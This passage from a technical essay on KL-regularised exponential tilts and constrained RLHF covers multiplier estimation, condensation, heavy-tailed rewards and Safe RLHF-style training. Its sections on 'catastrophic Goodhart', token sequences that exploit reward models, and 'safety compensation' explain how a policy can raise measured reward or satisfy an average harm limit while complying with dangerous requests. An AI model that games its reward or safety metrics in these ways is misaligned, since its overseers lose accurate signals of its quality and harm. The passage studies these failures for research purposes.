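To raise mean reward to 1 with no safety constraint, we set λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0. The divergence is then 0.5 nats, and mean safety falls to −0.5. To keep mean safety at 0 as well, λ₂ must be half of λ₁, and the reward equation becomes 0.75λ₁ = 1. This gives λ₁ ≈ 1.33 and λ₂ ≈ 0.67, and the divergence rises to 0.67 nats.

Safety needs a non-zero multiplier even though p already meets the safety target, as with the length cap in the four-answer example, and the reward multiplier must rise by a third to compensate. Because a multiplier also depends on the other constraints and on the correlations between the scores, it does not measure how much a developer cares about a score.

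The combined exponent is 1.33 · (reward + 0.5 · safety). The sum in brackets is the part of reward that safety does not predict, and it has 75% of the variance of reward. With safety held fixed, the tilt can only use this part, so a stronger correlation makes the same target more expensive:

| Correlation | Safety when only reward is constrained | Reward multiplier, safety held at 0 | Safety multiplier | KL divergence (nats) |
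|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −0.9 | −0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 2.63 |

If the correlation between reward and safety were +0.5, raising reward to 1 would also raise safety to 0.5. A safety floor of 0 would then already be met, so its multiplier would be 0, but an equality constraint would need a multiplier of −0.67 to bring safety back to 0.

Now suppose the developer fixes β = 1, as in RLHF, instead of fixing a reward target. With a correlation of −0.5, holding safety at 0 requires a safety multiplier of 0.5. Mean reward then falls from 1 to 0.75, and the divergence falls from 0.5 to 0.375 nats. The same safety constraint can therefore increase divergence or lower reward, depending on whether the developer fixes the reward target or β.

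Nearly redundant constraints affect each other strongly. If word count and token count have a correlation of 0.99, raising the token target by a tenth of a standard deviation with the word target fixed changes the token multiplier by about +5 and the word multiplier by about −5. The resulting KL divergence is 0.25 nats, compared with 0.005 if only tokens are constrained.

### How does an unconstrained quantity respond?

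Let U be any quantity that no constraint mentions, such as the number of caveats in an answer. The derivative that gave C applies to U as well: raising λ_j by a small amount changes the mean of U at the rate Cov(U, f_j). Combining this with the formula for the multipliers gives

change in mean of U = Cov(U, f) · C⁻¹ · (change in a)

where Cov(U, f) is the row of covariances between U and the constrained statistics.

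The numbers in Cov(U, f) · C⁻¹ are the coefficients of a linear regression. Suppose we sample answers from the current tilt and use least squares to fit U as a constant plus a weighted sum of the constrained statistics. The weight on reward is the change in the mean of U per unit increase in the reward target, with the other targets held fixed. Avellaneda proved this for securities, where the sensitivity of one security's model price to the market price of another equals a regression coefficient. With many prompts, the regression should compare answers to the same prompt, because only covariances within prompts count.

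The four-answer example was a case of this. Under p, 60% of helpful answers are long, compared with 20% of unhelpful ones, so the regression coefficient of length on helpfulness is 0.4. Raising the share of helpful answers by 30 percentage points should therefore raise the share of long answers by 12 points, and it did, from 40% to 52%. The prediction is exact here because helpfulness has only two values and the tilt doesn't change the mix of long and short answers within each group.

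Adding a constraint can change a quantity that the reward alone would not. In the example with normal scores and a correlation of −0.5, suppose the number of caveats is uncorrelated with reward and has a correlation of 0.4 with safety. Raising only reward to 1 does not change the average number of caveats. If we also hold safety at 0, that average rises by 0.27 standard deviations, because the safety factor gives more weight to answers with more caveats.

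An exact tilt depends only on correlation, so the regression does not need to be causal. The tilt reweights outputs that p can already produce, so if caveats and safety occur together, favouring one favours the other, whatever the reason for the link. A small change in targets does not affect the part of U that the regression leaves unexplained. Statistics with slack constraints are treated like the unmeasured quantities, since their means can also drift.

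The coefficients describe the current tilt and can change when the tilt changes. In the three-answer example, let U be the share of plain answers, which earn 1 point each. Under p, the coefficient on reward is +0.09, so a small increase in the target mean reward makes plain answers more common. Their share rises from 25% to 26.1% as the mean reward reaches 1, then falls because a 1-point answer is below average once the mean passes 1. At a mean of 1.5, the share is 21.4% and the coefficient is −0.2. A regression on the reference policy's answers would have predicted a share of 31.8% at that mean.

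### Estimating the multipliers from stored samples

Computing A(λ) exactly requires a sum over every possible output. Khalifa and colleagues instead estimate the tilted means from N outputs, y₁ to y_N, drawn once from p. For any trial multipliers, output y_j gets the weight w_j = exp(λ₁f₁(y_j) + … + λ_k f_k(y_j)), and the estimated mean of f_i is

Σ w_j f_i(y_j) / Σ w_j

Gradient descent adjusts the multipliers until the estimated means match the targets. Only the weights depend on the multipliers, so the same outputs and scores can be reused for many targets. An earlier finance paper, *Weighted Monte Carlo* by Avellaneda, Buff and colleagues, uses a similar method. It reweights simulated market paths to reproduce known prices, exactly or in a least-squares sense, while changing the weights as little as possible in KL divergence.

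This works only if the stored sample contains enough of the outputs that the tilt favours. A typical output of the tilt is roughly exp(KL) times as probable under the tilt as under p, so we need about exp(KL) draws from p to see such outputs in the right proportion. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a sample of about this size is necessary and sufficient when the log of the probability ratio stays close to its average. The result also covers the weighted average above. A small sample is enough at 0.67 nats, but we need about 22,000 draws at 10 nats and about 485 million at 20 nats. Each prompt needs its own sample.

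If the sample is too small, the error estimated from it can be too small as well. Chatterjee and Diaconis take 100 fair coin tosses and reweight them to match a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The divergence is 8.2 nats, so roughly 3,700 sequences are needed. They found that the standard error estimated from the sample stayed fairly small throughout, even when the actual error was large. Small samples contain almost none of the heavily weighted sequences, and the remaining weights are all close to zero, so they vary little and the estimated error is small.

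The true variance, by contrast, can greatly overstate how many draws are needed. In the coin example, it gives about 2.8 million. It can also be harder to analyse. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) studied samplers for rare events in systems with a little random noise in *Beyond exponential tilting*. Variance and KL divergence gave the same growth rates for the required sample size, but the variance analysis of the standard sampler needed extra assumptions.

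Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. This check can also fail. Suppose p gives a million outputs equal probability, and the target distribution gives half of its probability to one of them. Until that output appears in a sample, all the weights are equal and the check misses the problem.

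Huang and colleagues measured how the estimated multiplier depends on the number of prompts and responses for a seven-billion-parameter model with one safety constraint. With 128 responses per prompt, the estimate stabilized after about 600 prompts for reasonably large safety margins. With 1,000 prompts but fewer than about 100 responses to each, the estimate was too high, especially when the required improvement in safety was large.

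This is probably because reweighting can't raise a prompt's estimated mean reward above the reward of its best stored response. In the three-answer example, 32% of prompts with four stored answers would have no long answer, so their estimated mean reward could never exceed 1. The fitted multiplier has to rise to make up for these prompts. A model trained with it would probably be safer than the developer asked for, but also further from the reference policy than necessary.

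Sampling in stages reduces the number of draws. Raising the mean of a normal score by four standard deviations moves the distribution 8 nats from p, which takes about 3,000 draws from p. If we move one standard deviation at a time and draw a fresh sample after each step, each step covers only 0.5 nats and needs far fewer draws. But for a language model, each new sample has to come from an intermediate tilt, which usually means training the model part of the way first.

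Correlated statistics magnify the remaining sampling error, because C⁻¹ multiplies errors in the estimated means just as it multiplies changes in the targets. In the table's last row, where reward and safety have a correlation of −0.9, an error of 0.05 in mean reward shifts the two multipliers by 0.26 and 0.24. With uncorrelated scores, the same error would shift the reward multiplier by 0.05 and leave the safety multiplier unchanged.

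## When does conditioning on several averages not produce a tilt?

An exponential tilt exists only if its normaliser is finite. When a statistic has no upper limit, meeting the targets can require multipliers that make the normaliser infinite. In that case, most outputs in a batch that meets the targets are ordinary, and one extreme output brings the average up to its target.

### Two constraints that fail only together

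Suppose each output has a positive score x, and scores under the reference policy follow the positive half of a bell curve, with density proportional to exp(−x²/6). The mean score is 1.38 and the mean of x² is 3. A developer wants to lower the mean score to 1 and keep the mean of x² at 3.

A tilt can meet either constraint alone. The reference policy already has the target mean square of 3, and a multiplier of −0.44 on x lowers the mean to its target of 1. But this tilt also lowers the mean square to 1.69, so meeting both targets requires a positive multiplier on x². If we raise this multiplier while holding the mean at 1, the mean square grows until the multiplier reaches 1/6. At that value, the tilt cancels the reference policy's factor exp(−x²/6) and leaves the exponential distribution, with density exp(−x) and mean square 2. Any larger multiplier makes the weights grow without limit as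 x increases, so the normaliser is infinite. No tilt therefore has mean 1 and a mean square above 2, although many other distributions do.

*A Note About the Uniform Distribution on the Intersection of a Simplex* (Chatterjee, 2010) describes what large batches look like instead. Its theorem is about n positive numbers chosen uniformly from all lists with mean 1 and mean square b. Conditioning a batch from the reference policy above on these two averages gives the same distribution, because all batches with the same mean and mean square have the same density.

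- For b above 1 and up to 2, each number follows a tilt with two multipliers, with density proportional to exp(−rx² − sx). At b = 2, r is zero and the distribution is exponential.
- For b above 2, any fixed group of the numbers behaves like independent draws from the exponential distribution, whatever b is. The largest number is close to the square root of (b − 2)n, and the second largest is negligible by comparison.

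With n = 10,000 and b = 3, the outlier is about 100. The largest of the other numbers is typically about 10.

| | Outlier | Other 9,999 numbers | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the mean | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Contribution to the mean square | about 1 | about 2 | 3 |

A random member of this batch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the outlier. As the batch grows, the member's distribution therefore approaches the exponential distribution, whose mean square is 2, even though the member's mean square is exactly 3 at every batch size.

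### Why does one output make up the whole difference?

Under the exponential distribution, a number exceeds 100 with probability exp(−100), so the outlier lowers the log-probability by about 100 nats, or 0.01 nats per draw for 10,000 draws. Changing all the draws a little lowers it far more. For example, a gamma distribution with shape 1/2 has mean 1 and mean square 3 when scaled to fit, and its KL divergence from the exponential is 0.22 nats per draw, or about 2,200 nats in total. Two equal outliers would have to be about 71 each, which lowers the log-probability by 141 nats. That is 41 more than for one outlier, and the larger number of ways to choose a pair makes up for only about 9 of them.

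The outlier's negative log-probability, divided by the number of draws, shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. Distributions with the required averages can therefore come as close to the exponential as we like, but none of them is closest.

Physicists call this effect condensation. In *Constraint driven condensation in large fluctuations of linear statistics*, Szavits-Nossan, Evans and Majumdar (2013) trace it to the same limit on the second multiplier. They also estimate that in a finite batch of n draws, the outlier appears only when b exceeds 2 by at least about 4 divided by the cube root of n. The threshold is therefore about 2.2 for 10,000 draws and 2.9 for 100. Below it, many slightly larger numbers are still more likely than one huge one.

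### Nam's theorem for several unbounded statistics

*Large Deviations and Localization of the Microcanonical Ensembles Given by Multiple Constraints* (Nam, 2018) extends the result to lists of statistics that increase without limit, such as x, x² and x³. Each statistic must outgrow the previous one even when the previous one is raised to some fixed power above 1. Further technical conditions rule out statistics that grow too slowly or too irregularly. Each batch is again drawn uniformly from the batches of positive numbers that meet every target within a small margin.

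In the limit, a single draw follows the highest-entropy distribution (the closest to uniform) that keeps the mean of the fastest-growing statistic at or below its target and meets every other target exactly. The fastest-growing statistic's target is in effect a cap. To see whether the cap binds, we solve for the tilt without this statistic and compute the statistic's mean under that tilt. If the target is lower than this mean, the cap binds and the full tilt exists. If the target is higher, the statistic's multiplier is zero and the constraint has no effect on a typical draw. Nam proves that a single output then accounts for the excess, under a further condition on growth rates that powers of x satisfy.

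The outlier is smaller when the last statistic grows faster. *Condensation phenomena in fat-tailed distributions* (2013) shows that when the constraint is on the mean of x^k, the outlier's size is proportional to the k-th root of the batch size. In a batch of 10,000, an outlier of about 22 is enough to account for an excess of 1 in the mean cube.

Adding a constraint can also restore the tilt. Suppose we keep the mean at 1 and the mean square at 3, and also fix the mean cube at some value above 9, the lowest that these two averages allow. Because no tilt on x and x² alone meets the first two targets, Nam's theorem gives an ordinary tilt with three multipliers. A negative multiplier on x³ keeps the normaliser finite, so the multiplier on x² can be as large as necessary. Some outputs still have extreme scores, and the third constraint determines how large those scores are and how often they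 occur. With a mean cube of 106, about one draw in 10,000 has a score around 100.

Nam shows that no outlier forms when there is only one constraint. The tilt exp(−cx) has mean 1/c, so it can reach any positive mean. An outlier would also have to make up a fixed share of the total, leaving less for the other numbers. If one of 10,000 numbers with mean 1 made up 10% of the total, the others would have to average 0.9, which shrinks the volume of possible batches by a factor of about exp(1,050). In Chatterjee's example, the outlier makes up a third of the sum of squares but only 1% of the sum, so it restricts the other numbers very little.

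This protection comes from starting with the uniform distribution, but a language model starts from a fixed p. If scores under p already follow the exponential distribution, conditioning on a mean square of 3 produces an outlier even without another constraint, because every positive multiplier on x² makes the normaliser infinite. *Condensation for random variables conditioned by the value of their sum* (2018) analyses this case and finds that the largest term alone accounts for the excess. Whether conditioning on a reward model's average score produces a tilt therefore depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under p.

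### Heavy-tailed rewards

A reward is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and so is the square of an exponentially distributed variable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if reward is heavy-tailed under p, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has mean reward above M and KL divergence from p below ε.

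The proof constructs the policy by taking all outputs with reward above a threshold t, raising their total probability to c/t, and scaling down the probabilities of the rest. Mean reward rises by about c or more, because the favored outputs all have reward above t. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the original total probability of those outputs. For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t rises.

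Suppose that rewards start at 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t³, so that the mean under p is 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives:

| Threshold | New share of outputs above it | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |

If reward followed an exponential distribution with the same starting mean, raising the mean to 16.5 would require a divergence of at least 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that for light-tailed rewards, a limit on the divergence always limits the mean.

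The policies in the table behave almost exactly like p on nearly every prompt. If true quality is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, measured reward rises without limit while true quality ends up no better than under p. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them, and note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

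### When does selecting for reward still improve quality?

Filtering has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues write measured reward as true quality plus an error. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of the outputs that pass the filter returns to its level under p as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. A similar result holds for RLHF with light-tailed errors as β approaches zero.

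All three results assume that error and quality are independent, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. In their counterexample, quality is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet a high threshold selects mediocre outputs with large errors. They say average quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the smallest error to pass. Average quality stays bounded in either case.

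*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also linked the harm from over-optimisation to the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) then dropped the independence assumption in two cases.

When quality and error are jointly normal, selecting for reward raises quality without limit as long as quality has the larger variance. Otherwise, selection can lower quality, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail. For example, if quality has variance 1, error has variance 4 and their correlation is −0.75, the regression coefficient of quality on reward is −0.25, so average quality falls by 0.25 for each extra point of measured reward.

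In their other case, the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest when quality is lowest. Quality is never negative and averages 1. If the error's tail falls as 1/x², average quality drops to about 0.0025 among outputs with measured reward above 20. Here a lighter power-law tail makes quality fall faster, because an error of a given size then indicates even lower quality. The error's tail alone is therefore not enough to predict how far quality falls.

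### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion (Starling 7B-alpha). Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also approximately normal, but Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

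Sampling can miss rare outputs, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high reward. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise mean reward by only about 0.02. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in that model, though a better search might find sequences with higher rewards or higher probabilities.

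Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking of answers but greatly enlarges extreme rewards. Under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from p, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

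They also trained a policy to search for token sequences that exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model, without altering the rewards. Under the KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and an outside reward model's score again rose and then fell. Penalties that weigh large probability ratios more heavily avoided the decline in both experiments. Both experiments measured quality with a reward model, so the size of the true loss is uncertain. But the search shows that a reward can look light-tailed on ordinary text and heavy-tailed on the outputs that optimisation finds.

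### Bounded scores and finite batches

A maximum output length keeps every score bounded, so none is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and the tilt exists as long as the targets lie strictly inside the attainable range. But the tilt can still meet those targets mainly by raising the probability of a few extreme outputs.

Suppose that rewards under p are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 (cut off far out in the tails), except that one output in a billion is an exploit with reward 100. To raise the mean reward to 1, the tilt uses a multiplier of 0.16. The exploit then makes up 0.84% of outputs and supplies 84% of the mean reward, while the average reward of all other outputs rises to 0.16. The divergence is 0.14 nats, compared with 0.5 nats without the exploit. In a test on 16,000 outputs from p, the exploit would almost certainly not appear, and the rewards would look normal.

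An exploit's effect depends on its reward relative to its rarity, because an advantage of R points multiplies its odds by exp(λR), where λ is the multiplier. In this example, 100 points easily make up for odds of one in a billion. With an advantage of 1.9 points, the sequence that Kwa and colleagues found would need a multiplier of about 700 to reach a probability of 1%, and ordinary good answers would dominate at much smaller multipliers.

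Even when a tilt exists, a passing batch may not resemble it if the batch is too small. In the earlier example with mean 1 and mean square 3, the tilt exists once scores are capped at 1,000. It is almost identical to the exponential distribution, except that about one output in a million scores close to 1,000. One such output would add about 100 to the mean square of a batch of 10,000, so a passing batch of that size contains one score near 100 instead. Only passing batches much larger than a million resemble the tilt. If we draw 10,000 outputs from the tilt itself, there is a 99% chance that none scores near 1,000, and the measured mean square will then be about 2 instead of 3.

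Arenaza, Risau-Gusman and colleagues (2026), in *Condensation Transition in Entropy-Constrained Probability Spaces*, found the same mismatch for numbers between 0 and 1. They studied lists of K probabilities that add to one and have a fixed entropy. When the entropy is below about log K − 0.42, one probability makes up a substantial share of the total and the rest stay close to 1/K. The corresponding tilt exists and has two peaks, but K independent draws from it usually add up to clearly more or less than one. The upper bound of 1 does not prevent the mismatch because it is K times the typical probability, and this ratio grows with the length of the list.

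RLHF trains a policy toward the tilt rather than conditioning on a batch whose averages meet the constraints, so the practical risk is a policy that gets its reward from outputs that were rare under the original model. Training cannot reinforce an output it never samples, and it may never sample an isolated exploit with probability one in a billion. The risk is greater when partial versions of the exploit also earn extra reward, because training can then approach it in steps.

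### Requirements with several closest distributions

Constraints on averages always define a convex set of distributions, but some reasonable requirements do not. Suppose the reference policy answers a question "yes" half the time, and a developer requires at least 90% of answers to be the same, whichever answer that is. A policy that answers "yes" 90% of the time and one that answers "no" 90% of the time both qualify, but an equal mixture of them does not.

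Each of these policies lies 0.37 nats from p, so there are two closest distributions. Half of the passing batches are mostly "yes" and half are mostly "no". A random draw from a random passing batch is therefore "yes" half the time, as under p, and that distribution fails the requirement. Two draws from the same large batch agree about 82% of the time, so they are not independent.

Grendar (2004), in *Conditional Equi-concentration of Types*, extends the Gibbs conditioning principle to such cases, where several distributions tie for the smallest KL divergence. Under the theorem, a draw follows a mixture of these distributions with equal weights. Equal weights are correct when the distributions are mirror images, as they are here. In general, a tie in KL divergence guarantees only the same exponential rate, and the smaller factors that Sanov's theorem ignores can make the weights unequal.

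A small change in p can also break an exact tie. If p answers "yes" 51% of the time, a batch of 100 with 90 yeses is about 25 times as likely as one with 90 noes. For batches of 1,000 with the same proportions, the ratio is about 10¹⁴, so nearly every passing batch is mostly "yes".

A cap on the variance of answer length is another non-convex requirement. A policy that always writes 50 tokens and one that always writes 500 both have zero variance, but a mixture of the two can have a high variance. Requiring that at least 90% of attempted answers be correct is an ordinary average constraint, even though it involves a ratio. It is equivalent to requiring a mean score of at least zero, where a correct answer scores 0.1, a wrong answer scores −0.9 and declining to answer scores 0.

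When a non-convex requirement is a choice between a few convex ones, such as "mostly yes or mostly no", we can solve for a tilt under each and keep the tilt with the smallest divergence.

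## How is helpfulness constrained by harmlessness in practice?

Most constrained safety training maximises a helpfulness reward r, minus the usual KL penalty, while capping the average of a harm cost c. The solution is a tilt with two factors:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · exp(−λ·c(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

λ is the exchange rate between cost and reward, so one extra point of cost lowers an answer's odds as much as losing λ points of reward. Papers on constrained RLHF usually call λ the multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also calls it a "shadow price", and *price* is the clearer name.

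Suppose a full answer to a risky question has reward 3 and harm score 2, and a cautious answer has reward 1 and harm score −1. With β = 1 and a harm multiplier of 0, the tilt multiplies the odds of the full answer against the cautious one by 7.4. With a multiplier of 1, subtracting the harm scores from the rewards gives the full answer a net score of 1 and the cautious answer a net score of 2, so the tilt multiplies the odds by 0.37. The net scores are equal when the multiplier is 2/3.

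The optimal multiplier λ also measures how much the objective would improve under a looser limit on harm: raising the limit on the average harm score by 0.1 raises the best attainable objective by about 0.1 · λ. Values of λ from different papers are not comparable, because doubling the scale of the harm scores halves λ.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) brought this kind of constraint into RLHF. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Separating the questions raised the raters' agreement rate to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, from 62% for a single overall preference.

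The harmlessness rankings determine only differences between costs, so the researchers also used the safety labels to set the cost model's zero point, with harmful answers meant to have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. In the three rounds of training, the sign of the cost matched the label for 85% to 96% of test answers.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted no response to any prompt to have a cost above zero. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They add a constant d to the average to make the limit stricter when harmful responses are still too common.

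Training alternates between updating the model to increase reward minus λ times cost and updating the multiplier λ. λ rises when the model's recent average cost is above the limit and falls when that average is below the limit, but it never goes below zero.

The researchers ran this procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that follows instructions but has little safety training. Each round used new answers, new labels and new reward and cost models. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the training data. On an evaluation set, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B, by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. Some of these gains probably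 came from the attacks and the fresh data rather than from the constraint.

### Why could a moving price beat a fixed one?

Dai and colleagues also trained models on reward minus a fixed weight times cost, with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Training with the two lowest weights sacrificed harmlessness, and training with the three highest sacrificed helpfulness. The models trained with weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

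In theory, a multiplier that changes during training should have no such advantage. Training with a fixed multiplier gives a policy whose average cost can't be reduced without also reducing reward minus the KL penalty. Once a changing multiplier settles, the result is the same as if training had used its final value throughout.

The seven weights were far apart, however, and a wrong weight can greatly reduce mean reward. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a correlation of −0.5 between reward and safety and β = 1, the right weight was 0.5 and mean reward was 0.75. A weight of 2 lowers mean reward to 0, its level under the reference policy, and a weight of 5 lowers it to −1.5. Some untested weight between 0.5 and 5 may therefore have matched Safe RLHF.

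Real training also differs from the theory in ways that could favour a multiplier that changes during training. A run stops after a limited number of steps, and a model that starts with harmful answers half the time may benefit from a high multiplier early on and a lower one later. Dai and colleagues also compared the models by win rates, which the tilt does not optimise, so a policy could win more comparisons without achieving a better value of the objective. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

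Adjusting the multiplier during training also removes the need to retune it by hand. The right value depends on the prompts, the cost model and the current limit, and the first two changed in every round. By the third round the model was already fairly safe, and training mostly improved helpfulness while holding harmlessness steady.

### Solving for the price before training

Huang and colleagues showed that a fixed multiplier λ can work well if the developer computes it before training. Their method finds λ by minimising the dual function on stored answers, then trains the model once, using the helpfulness reward plus λ times the safety score as an ordinary reward. Changing the safety limit requires recomputing λ from the stored scores and training once more, whereas the alternating method must keep adjusting λ during training.

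They trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a model to pairs of preferred and rejected answers without reinforcement learning. To create each pair, they took two answers and chose the winner at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability implied by the combined score. If the model fits these pairs perfectly, it reproduces the tilted distribution.

Huang and colleagues tested eight safety targets on Alpaca-7B, from allowing the mean safety score to fall by 1.4 points to requiring it to rise by 5.4. The trained models came close to the predicted improvements and nearly satisfied the constraints, so one training run can approximate the calculated tilt. However, the results don't show that the cost model is right about harm, because it was used both to set the constraint and to measure the result.

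In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo, their models had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety among the methods tested, which included the first-round Safe RLHF model. So a good trade-off does not require updating the multiplier during training, though the two methods also used different training algorithms.

A second version trains one language model on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences, so it needs no reward or cost model. Rearranging the tilt formula shows that a response's score equals β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference policy's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. These scaled log ratios can therefore replace the scores when solving for the multiplier.

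### Guarantees from a fixed set of comparisons

If the scores are estimated from a limited number of human comparisons, a policy can satisfy a constraint on the estimated scores but violate it on the true ones. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* studies this problem for preferences that come from different groups or concern different qualities. One score is the objective, and the average of the other must stay above a minimum.

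The paper assumes that each true score is a weighted sum of known features and derives a bound, ε, on the error of the estimated score that holds with high probability. A cautious version of its algorithm raises the required minimum score by ε and searches for the multiplier by bisection. With high probability, the resulting policy meets the original minimum on true scores. If the algorithm cannot find a policy that meets the raised minimum, it returns none.

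The experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of helpfulness and safety preferences. Here safety was the objective, and mean helpfulness had to be at least 70% of the way from the reference policy's mean to the highest attainable mean.

| Training data | Reference policy | Constrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated safety | −1.900 | −1.603 |
| Estimated helpfulness (floor −0.647) | −0.887 | −0.648 |
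| Shortfall from the floor | 0.2394 | 0.0006 |

On about 7,000 test comparisons, the constrained policy had no shortfall in harmlessness. But the experiment only reweighted two stored answers per prompt, and it scored both helpfulness and harmlessness with the fitted reward models. It demonstrated how to calculate the multiplier without training a language model. It also used a faster step-size rule that the theorems do not cover.

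### Why can the price oscillate during training?

Alternating between updating the model and updating the multiplier on harm can overshoot the harm limit. The multiplier keeps rising while the model is too harmful, so it is still high when the model reaches the limit. The model then becomes more cautious than necessary, the multiplier falls too far, and the model starts giving harmful answers again.

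*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* explains the cycle with a simple game between two numbers, u and v, whose solution is at zero. At each step u increases by αv and v decreases by αu, where α is the step size. The squared distance from the solution becomes

(u + αv)² + (v − αu)² = (1 + α²) · (u² + v²)

so the pair spirals outwards. At α = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. In RLHF the KL penalty damps the model's half of the cycle but not the price's, so the standard guarantees cover only the average of all the models seen during training. Developers deploy the last one.

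The paper's example has two answers. The harmful one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, and the safe one has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3. Limiting the average cost to zero allows the harmful answer at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference policy itself, which corresponds to a multiplier of exactly 1. With β = 0.05, small errors in the multiplier have large effects. The tilted policy gives the harmful answer 76% of the time at a multiplier of 0.9 and 5.5% of the time at 1.1. Ordinary alternating updates kept oscillating in this example.

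To correct this, the method anticipates the next step. It updates the multiplier using twice the current gap between the average harm score and the limit, minus the previous gap. When the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6, the update uses 0.2, so the multiplier grows more slowly before the model reaches the limit. The paper proves that the last model and the last multiplier approach the solution at a geometric rate if the policy can be any distribution. For a neural network, they approach a region around the solution whose size depends on the training errors.

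In an experiment with Alpaca-7B, the new method met the safety constraint and scored higher on both reward and safety than ordinary alternating training. The experiment deliberately used large step sizes that make alternating training unstable, so the advantage may be smaller in a well-tuned run.

### Using the price without training

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does not change the model's parameters. It calculates the multiplier λ from a small set of prompts and sampled answers, using binary search, which works because average cost under the tilted distribution never rises as λ increases. For each user prompt, the system samples several answers and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. Because this method, *best-of-N sampling*, picks the top answer instead of sampling from the tilted distribution, experiments have to confirm that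 the calculated λ still suits it.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the calculated multiplier was 0.6. Lower multipliers violated the cost limit, and higher ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The same pattern appeared with Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. On 1,024 test prompts scored by separate reward and cost models, best-of-N with the calculated multiplier did best among training-free methods. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall.

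When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, its ratings hardly changed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. The paper attributes this to the judge, which seemed to rate overall quality rather than helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. The multiplier may also have improved the cost model's scores more than it improved actual safety.

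### How very safe answers offset harmful ones

All of these methods limit the average harm score, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose 10% of answers have a harm score of +5 and 90% have a score of −1. The average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. If the 10% are the answers to dangerous requests, the model could comply with every dangerous request and still meet the limit.

When the limit applies to average cost, making safe answers safer leaves room for more harmful ones. If safe answers have a cost of −1, a limit of zero allows up to one answer in six to have a cost of +5. If safe answers have a cost of −10, the same limit allows up to two in three. The tilt raises an answer's odds by the same factor whether its cost falls from −1 to −10 or from +10 to +1.

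Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer. This follows from the theory, because a slack constraint has a multiplier of zero, so training optimizes reward alone.

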